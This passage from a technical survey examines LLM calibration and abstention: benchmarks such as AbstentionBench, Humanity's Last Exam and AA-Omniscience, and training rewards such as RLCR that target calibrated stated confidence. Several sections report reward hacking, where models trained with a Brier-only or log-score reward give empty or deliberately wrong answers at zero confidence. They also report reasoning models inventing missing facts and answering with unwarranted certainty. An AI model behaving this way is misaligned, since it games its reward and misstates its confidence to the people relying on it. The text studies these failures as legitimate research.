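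The researchers took mathematics and science problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU and deleted everything before the final question. What remained might be a question about how many apples are left, with the starting number missing. They also used an existing set of unanswerable word problems. A language model judged whether each response abstained, either by saying "I don't know" or by pointing out what was missing. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

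R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate on the answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and solved the resulting problem.

This weakens the case that stated confidence is more reliable in mathematics than in other domains. Checking should reveal a missing quantity, but a model trained on problems that always have a solution may learn to assume that every problem has one. Its checks then test whether the steps follow from the numbers, including those it invented.

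Both of those models learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, so the 24% is weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the saved versions of Tülu 3 after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention for most kinds of question, though not for those with missing context. RLVR then reduced abstention. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 gave consistent results. This is one of the few direct tests of a model before and after RLVR, and it supports the view that rewarding correctness discourages models from admitting ignorance.

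Raising s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and got worse on the word problems. R1-Distill showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave definite final answers, which are the part most users read.

The study provides limited evidence about calibration because it never asked the models for a probability, and a model that answers an impossible question might still state low confidence if asked. The judge also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B, the model from which s1.1 was trained, was among the best at abstaining and declined more questions than any other model in Zeng and colleagues' study, so its abstention rate had further to fall than most. A system prompt describing when to abstain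 improved both kinds of model, so at least some of the failure comes from default behavior.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports that interpretation. It finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Guo and colleagues found much the same for wrong answers to factual questions.

### Forecasting, medicine and long texts

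Forecasts have a correct answer, but nobody can check it when the model responds. A good forecaster must often stay near 50% or 60% however long it thinks. Reasoning models have done well where the right probability follows from known statistics, as in the test on life expectancy by Michael and colleagues. They have done less well on real events, both in Nel's study and in the two studies of forecast ranges. None of these studies tested a model before and after RLVR, so they don't show whether the training helped or harmed its forecasts.

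The worst medical result in *AbstentionBench* came from MediQ, a set of clinical questions with important details about the patient left out. Recall was close to zero, so the models almost never said they needed more information. This was also true of ordinary models, so reasoning training isn't the main cause. The failure is still worrying because patients seldom provide every relevant detail in their first message. A model could be well calibrated on medical exams, whose questions contain all the necessary facts, and still be unreliable when details are missing.

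Calibration is harder to define for long texts. If a model writes a report with 20 factual claims, of which 18 are true, the report as a whole is neither right nor wrong. An evaluator can split it into claims and ask for a confidence in each, but the claims depend on one another, and the result changes with how finely the evaluator splits the text. A question of taste or morality may have no correct answer to check the model's confidence against. *AbstentionBench* treats such questions as ones a model shouldn't answer definitively, which tests whether the model recognizes a disagreement but not whether its stated confidence is accurate.

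### Humanity's Last Exam

For commercial models, the longest public record of stated confidence is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The exam has 2,500 expert questions, about 40% of them in mathematics. Models give an answer and a confidence, and the leaderboard reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

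Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than ECE for the same bins. In the ten-answer example used earlier to explain ECE, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.2, the RMS error is 0.255 and ECE is 0.25.

Like ECE, the RMS error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so adding it to accuracy gives an upper bound on the model's average confidence. The table shows this bound for the two top-ranked models and for others named in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, with figures from May 2026, and in a February version of *Humanity's Last Exam*.

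| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
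| Top-ranked model | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

Accuracy alone could explain why the top model's calibration error is 44 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick's. Its accuracy is 49 points higher, so it would have the same error if it stated about 94% confidence every time. Accuracy can't explain why the second-ranked model's error is 20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 51, because the two are equally accurate. The second-ranked model's average confidence can't have been above 67%.

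Some models reached lower calibration errors well before accuracy was high. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that both models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. On the current leaderboard, models with accuracies between 19% and 22% have calibration errors from 34 to 72, a range too wide for their small differences in accuracy to explain.

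The way the organizers chose the questions also exaggerates the progress. A short-answer question could enter the exam only if several leading models of the time had answered it incorrectly. On such questions, any confidence those models state counts as overconfidence, even if they are well calibrated in general. Newer models had no part in the selection, so some of the fall from the early calibration errors of more than 80 would have happened even if calibration had not improved.

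Faulty questions can make a model look overconfident, because a confident correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and could confirm only 668 as originally written. It repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. But if average confidence stayed the same, the overall gain would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by only 7 to 10 points, leaving most of a calibration error of 40 or 50 points unexplained.

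The leaderboard doesn't give the direction of the error either. Llama 4 Maverick must have been overconfident, because its confidence can't be 83 points below its 6% accuracy. The top-ranked model's error of 39 is compatible with any average confidence from 16% to 94%. Recent models may be underconfident. On a web-search benchmark described in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were underconfident. GPT-5.4 stated about 25% confidence when its chance of success was about 75%. The post suggests that OpenAI overcorrected for the overconfidence of earlier models.

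### Factual tests that penalize wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns nothing. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. Answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above 50%, so the test measures whether a model can tell when its chance is above that threshold, without requiring it to state a probability.

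The following table shows the share of right answers for three models and the share of wrong answers, which is calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the score each model would have had if every answer that wasn't right had been wrong. The difference between this and the net score is what the model gained by declining to answer or answering only in part. GPT-5.5's figures come from an earlier Artificial Analysis snapshot and are for the original set of questions, which was somewhat easier.

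| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Net score without declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original questions) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 17 |

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the test, and its higher accuracy explains most of its lead over GPT-5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only slightly more questions right than GPT-5.5, but it scores 34 points higher because it rarely gives a wrong answer. When it answers, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

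A model can also decline too many questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. But its net score isn't among the three highest, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. The hallucination rate alone can't show whether it could answer fewer questions than the others or declined some it could have answered.

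Progress on this kind of test has been fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero at the benchmark's release in November 2025. Anthropic led at the time because its models gave few wrong answers, whereas the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models depended more on accuracy. Fable 5.1 now has the profile its competitors had then. It has the highest accuracy, but it gives a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it doesn't get right.

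Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a similar shift. On factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, so the additional answers were wrong about as often as they were right. Yet the new model was better at most of the coding, science and professional tasks that Anthropic tested.

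## Rewarding calibrated confidence during training

AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers when testing a finished model, but developers can also build such a penalty into the training reward. Fan and colleagues argue that this is necessary because rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration. Skywork's results suggest that calibration can sometimes improve with a correctness reward, but that reward doesn't ensure it.

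### Proper scoring rules as rewards

A proper scoring rule is a natural reward for stated confidence because an honest probability earns the best expected score. The Brier score is one such rule, but it is a penalty, so the reward is its negative, $-(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Used alone, this reward lets a model get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, which is much easier than solving the problem. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$. That is −0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0, the maximum, for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

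Damani and colleagues saw this when they took a model they had already trained with RLVR and trained it further with the Brier reward alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all 0.

Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), keeps the correctness reward and subtracts the Brier penalty:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

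The reward for a correct answer is 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. The reward for a wrong answer is −0.81 at 90%, −0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0%.

### Why RLCR rewards both honesty and accuracy

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] + (1-p)(-q^2) = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence. It is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

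For example, a model might choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it states those probabilities as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Stating 100% confidence in the first would reduce its expected reward to 0.20.

The formula also shows that the incentive to correct small errors is weak. Misstating confidence by 10 points lowers the average reward by only 0.01, and misstating it by 30 points lowers it by 0.09. The theorem describes only the behavior that earns the highest reward, and training may not reach it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* explains that accuracy here means producing the answer with the highest probability. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model will become better at finding answers.

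*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects rewards of this kind to exams that discourage guessing. On these exams, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. AA-Omniscience uses this scoring with $t = 0.5$. If a model answers whenever $t$ is below its stated confidence, RLCR's reward is equivalent to a weighted average of its scores on such exams for every $t$ from 0 to 1, with more weight on low values of $t$. A model that exaggerates its confidence therefore answers on exams where it should have left a blank.

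### Rewards that favor a deliberately wrong answer

The logarithmic score, which gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. But adding it to the correctness reward works less well than subtracting the Brier penalty, because a model can earn more from a deliberately wrong answer than from a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 if the model gives it zero confidence.

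The table shows the expected reward for an honest model under five schemes.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | RLCR | Correctness with double Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

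Under the log score, an honest attempt is better than giving up only if its chance of success is above about 65%, compared with 50% under a double Brier penalty.

Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this problem. At every stated confidence $q$, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the correctness reward. For the Brier penalty, the difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, which is never above 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just large enough. For the log score, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough. A developer can still meet the condition by giving the log score less weight and not allowing extreme confidence. Tan and colleagues calculate that with a weight of about 0.19, keeping confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%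 is enough.

Damani and colleagues first demonstrated the failure in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. When trained with RLCR, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. When trained with the log score, it answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time. The log score did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

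Tan and colleagues did find the failure on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, sometimes ones needed for the answer.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
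| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The proportional losses were largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, because an honest attempt at those is least likely to earn a reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing on DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, but did little harm on Big-Math, where the model got most problems right.

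The two studies conflict less than they seem. Damani and colleagues also trained with missing paragraphs, but their HotpotQA test questions included all the necessary evidence, so the model had less reason to give up. Their model was also larger. Still, on six other datasets, some of them hard, it was about as accurate with the log score as with RLVR, so a faulty reward doesn't always lead a model to give up.

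Proper rewards can still push confidence in different directions. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues designed other proper rewards that penalize one more than the other, and the trained models generally leaned in the direction the theory predicted. A developer of medical software could use such a reward to penalize overconfidence more heavily.

### Earlier schemes

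RLCR was not the first attempt to reward calibrated confidence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, used the reward

$$R = 1 - 2(a-q)^2$$

They sampled 100 answers to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions and had GPT-4 summarize where the answers disagreed. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these summaries and on confidence scores based on how often the samples agreed, then trained it on the reward with PPO.

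This is the Brier reward on a different scale, with no separate term for correctness. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1, the same as a right answer with full confidence. Even so, accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 37.1% to 35.9% during the reinforcement learning. Each training stage lasted about an hour or less, which may have been too short for the model to learn to exploit the flaw.

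Most of the improvement came before the reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.667 when the researchers asked the original model for its confidence, 0.370 after fine-tuning and 0.356 after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues call this measure ECE, but it is the average absolute difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), without grouping answers into bins. A model that was right 36% of the time and always stated 36% confidence would have an ordinary ECE of 0 but a score of 0.46 on this measure, so these figures aren't comparable with those for RLCR.

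Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied training on human preferences, where there is often no answer key. They randomly attached high or low confidence scores to otherwise identical responses and found that reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even for responses that people had rejected. A language model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward simply by expressing more confidence.

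They tried two remedies. In the first, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the responses people had chosen and low confidence on the rejected ones. In the second, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score for the response with its confidence statement removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of past scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence. If a response scores 1.5 and the average is 1.0, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1.

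This adjustment isn't a proper scoring rule because the reward is linear in $s$. The best confidence is therefore 100% for a response whose expected score is above average and 0% for one whose expected score is below. In practice, confidence stayed well short of those extremes after training. On CommonsenseQA, the adjustment cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.046 at about the same accuracy. AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the model was less overconfident, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

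Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their results for Llama 3 are mixed. ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons with the supervised model, usually as accuracy rose, which also often happens after RLVR.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the log score, capped to keep the penalty finite. Their reward has no correctness term either. To keep the model from making deliberate mistakes for a higher reward, they instead treated each answer as fixed once written and trained only the confidence that followed.

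On TriviaQA, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The AUROC was higher than the 0.821 they got from agreement among samples, which takes far more computation. Leng and colleagues' two methods barely helped in the same test, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

The improvement carried over unevenly to other subjects. On the medical questions of MedQA, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method does not train the model to reason. RLCR had already combined such training with a proper scoring rule by the time they presented their work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

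### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO. They left out the division by the standard deviation, which can cause overconfidence. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a confidence between 0 and 1. They prompted it to name specific doubts without fixing the answer.

They compared RLCR with an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model reads the RLVR model's reasoning and answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

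| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Big-Math | RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
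| Big-Math | RLCR with supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the RLVR model's own stated confidence. Higher accuracy can't explain the difference, because RLCR was slightly less accurate than RLVR. The RLCR model also learned to vary its confidence, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8, whereas nearly all of the RLVR model's were above 0.9.

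Asked for Jacques Sernas's nationality, the RLCR model guessed French with 40% confidence, noting that he had appeared in both French and Italian films. For the Jerlov Award question, it named another wrong scientist, but gave 25% confidence and remarked that the name wasn't well known in oceanography.

The MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that RLCR cut calibration error "by up to 90 percent", which matches the result on HotpotQA, but on the six other datasets average ECE fell by only a little over half, from 0.46 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that stated 50% confidence for every answer would have had an average ECE of 0.23 and a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21 on both. Much of the improvement on unfamiliar questions therefore came from no longer claiming near-certainty. RLCR's confidence was still more informative than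 a constant figure, as its AUROC of 0.68 shows.

The individual datasets show the same weakness, with RLCR's confidence moving in the right direction between easy and hard datasets, but not far enough. On SimpleQA, RLCR got 12.1% right with an ECE of 0.34, so it was still overconfident, though far less than the RLVR model, whose ECE was 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91.3% right with an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy must be mostly underconfidence, while the untrained base model had an ECE of 0.00.

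Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. RLCR worked well on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, where its ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. On Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained to reason, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR. One possible reason is that if a model rarely states low confidence, training has few examples of it to reinforce.

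Fan and colleagues found that even after RLCR, a model can still state the same few confidence values for both right and wrong answers. They attribute this to the model writing its confidence as text, which means training can influence the number only through a single reward for the response. Their alternative computes confidence inside the model in a way that lets training adjust it directly, and it had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on mathematics and programming.

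### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

RLCR helped less on mathematics. Its ECE averaged 0.10 over three math datasets, against 0.26 for RLVR, but its AUROC was only 0.67, below the classifier's 0.78. The model's analyses were often too vague to be useful. In one problem about a movie club, it failed to subtract some films that members had watched together and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis described the approach as reasonable and included doubts about the problem's wording.

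Damani and colleagues therefore added a short supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had DeepSeek-R1 write a step-by-step check of each, and fine-tuned the model on the results, which contained no confidence figures. AUROC on the math datasets rose to 0.78, so better analyses seem to have helped the model recognize its mistakes.

But average accuracy on the five datasets outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an apparently random number in the answer field. When they added a warning to the prompt not to put numbers there for non-mathematical questions, accuracy recovered to 49.8%.

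Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting error learned in training on numerical answers. With the new prompt, however, ECE on these datasets rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the variant's apparent calibration advantage may have come from giving low confidence to the misplaced numbers.

### The reward compared with reasoning about uncertainty

RLCR rewards accurate confidence and also has the model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model without the analysis and the RLVR model with it.

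| Model trained on HotpotQA | Tokens per HotpotQA response | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward lowered ECE much more than the analysis did. On HotpotQA, the reward lowered it by about 0.3 whether or not the model wrote an analysis, while the analysis lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. On the other datasets, the reward lowered it by 0.18 to 0.20 and the analysis by 0.05 to 0.07. The fairest test of the reward compares the two models that wrote an analysis, because both received the same instructions.

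This result doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves calibration. Even with analysis, the RLCR model's responses averaged only 249 tokens on HotpotQA and 300 on the other datasets, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a long chain of thought. The researchers also removed the analysis only at test time, and a model that never wrote one during training might have learned less from the reward.

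Another test used classifiers trained to judge answers from the text of RLVR or RLCR responses, with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR text, so the uncertainty analyses in those responses contained useful information. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either type of text, presumably because it could find the weak points in a solution by itself.

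Training the answer and the confidence together also seems to help. Damani and colleagues tried starting from the RLVR model and applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence, much as *Rewarding Doubt* trains the confidence but not the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. The confidence was therefore close to right on average but almost useless for finding mistakes. The researchers suggest that RLVR may have left the model in a poor state for further training. The high AUROC in *Rewarding Doubt*, which started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, is consistent with that.

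They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. ECE was 0.31, hardly better than with RLVR. This reward only trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so the model has no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the RLCR reward by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning, before the final answer.

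### Voting with confidence

Stated confidence can also help choose among several answers. In ordinary majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by its stated confidence:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\mathbb{1}[y_i = a]$$

If three responses give one answer with 30% confidence each and two give another with 70% each, the first answer wins an ordinary vote by three to two, but the second wins by 1.4 to 0.9 when votes are weighted by confidence.

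Averaged over seven datasets, voting weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than either ordinary voting or picking the single most confident response. It also beat two methods that used the probability of the generated text instead. Weighting wouldn't help if a model always stated 100% confidence, because every vote would count equally, as in ordinary voting.

The researchers also had the model write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidence figures. This improved the Brier score only modestly. The figures were usually close together, so there was little random variation to average out.

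### Whether confidence in rival answers adds up

If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in all the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100%. A model that answers "1903" with 90% confidence in one response and "1920" with 80% in another can't be right about both figures. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling several responses to each question, averaging the confidence $\bar{q}_k$ for each of the $K$ distinct answers, and testing whether

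$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{q}_k \le 1$$

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's total confidence across contradictory answers clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals were often higher because the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers, but they were much closer to 1 than the RLVR model's.

A developer can run this check on questions whose answers nobody knows, whereas ECE and AUROC require known answers. A total above 1 proves that at least some of the confidence is too high. A total of 1 doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time with 100% confidence also passes.

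## Whether calibration rewards cost accuracy

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. Ma and colleagues found a much larger drop when they trained Qwen3-8B on math problems. On AIME 2024, their RLCR model got 32.8% right, compared with 40.0% for their GRPO model.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gap is about two problems. Across all five of Ma and colleagues' test sets, RLCR's average accuracy loss depends on how the GRPO model, which was trained with a correctness reward alone, is prompted. The GRPO model averaged 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, while RLCR averaged 56.5%. A developer who chooses RLCR therefore loses about 1 point if they need a stated confidence anyway, or about 4 if they only want answers. When both models stated their confidence, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five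 sets.

Several other groups, including Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, have trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. The table compares the accuracy of models trained with RLCR and models trained with a correctness reward alone.

| Study | Model | Tested on | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
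| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Three math sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five math sets | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| | Qwen3-14B | Five math sets | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Five math sets | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Eight math sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Seven math sets | 46.0% | 49.4% |
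| | Qwen3-4B | Seven math sets | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Seven math sets | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Four programming sets | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Five math sets | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| *RL-ARC* | Qwen2.5-7B | Six math sets | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Six math sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Six math sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |

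RLCR was less accurate in 11 of the 14 comparisons, and the median difference was a loss of about 1.6 points. The losses are too common to dismiss, but they are probably slightly overstated, because researchers presenting a rival method have less reason to tune RLCR well. Damani and colleagues had the opposite incentive.

Models trained with RLCR can also do badly outside the subject they were trained on. In Wang, Zuo and colleagues' study, the model trained on mathematics with RLCR got 17.3% of GPQA questions right, while the GRPO model got 36.0%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so many of the RLCR model's answers were probably in the wrong format.

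### How a reward with the right optimum can still do harm

Damani and colleagues' theorem covers only the behavior that earns the most reward, where accuracy and calibration don't conflict. Training moves the model toward that behavior through many small updates based on sampled responses, and a single update can still make the model worse.

Suppose a model answers a hard question four times and is wrong every time, with confidences of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. RLCR's rewards are −0.01, −0.25, −0.81 and −0.81, which average −0.47. The first two rewards are 0.46 and 0.22 above the average, and the other two are 0.34 below it. GRPO applies each response's advantage, which is based on this difference, to all of the response's tokens, so it makes the first two responses more likely, including their wrong reasoning. Under a correctness reward, all four responses would earn 0 and the model would learn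 nothing from the question.

The reverse happens on an easy question. If the model answers correctly four times, three times at 90% confidence and once at 10%, the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.19. The last reward is 0.60 below the average, so training discourages a correct solution because its stated confidence was low.

These effects are smaller when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because RLCR's reward is never above 0 for a wrong answer or below 0 for a right one. The advantages in a group also add up to zero, so if low-confidence responses reason about as well as the others, the misplaced credit mostly cancels out over many questions and only adds noise. It does lasting harm only when stated confidence is linked to how the model reasons. For example, if the model tends to state low confidence after giving up early, training on questions like the first one will make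 it give up more often.

RLCR also rewards the same gain in accuracy more on easy questions than on hard ones. For a model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right, the expected reward is the square of that chance. Raising the chance from 10% to 20% on a hard question adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% on an easy one adds 0.17. With a reward for correctness alone, both improvements add 0.10. GRPO removes part of this difference because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation.

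Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When both models stated their confidence, RLCR scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500, the easiest of their test sets, and lower on both years of AIME, the hardest. Fan and colleagues' results don't fit, because RLCR helped most in their smallest model, for which the problems were hardest.

### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that for an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy and the changes that improve calibration point in opposing directions. They define the model's confidence on a question $x$ as an average over its possible responses:

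$$\mathrm{Conf}_\theta(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\phi(y)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the confidence attached to response $y$. The calibration loss $\ell$ measures how far this average is from the model's accuracy on the question. They then derive

$$\bigl\langle \nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}},\ \nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}} \bigr\rangle_{F^{-1}} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

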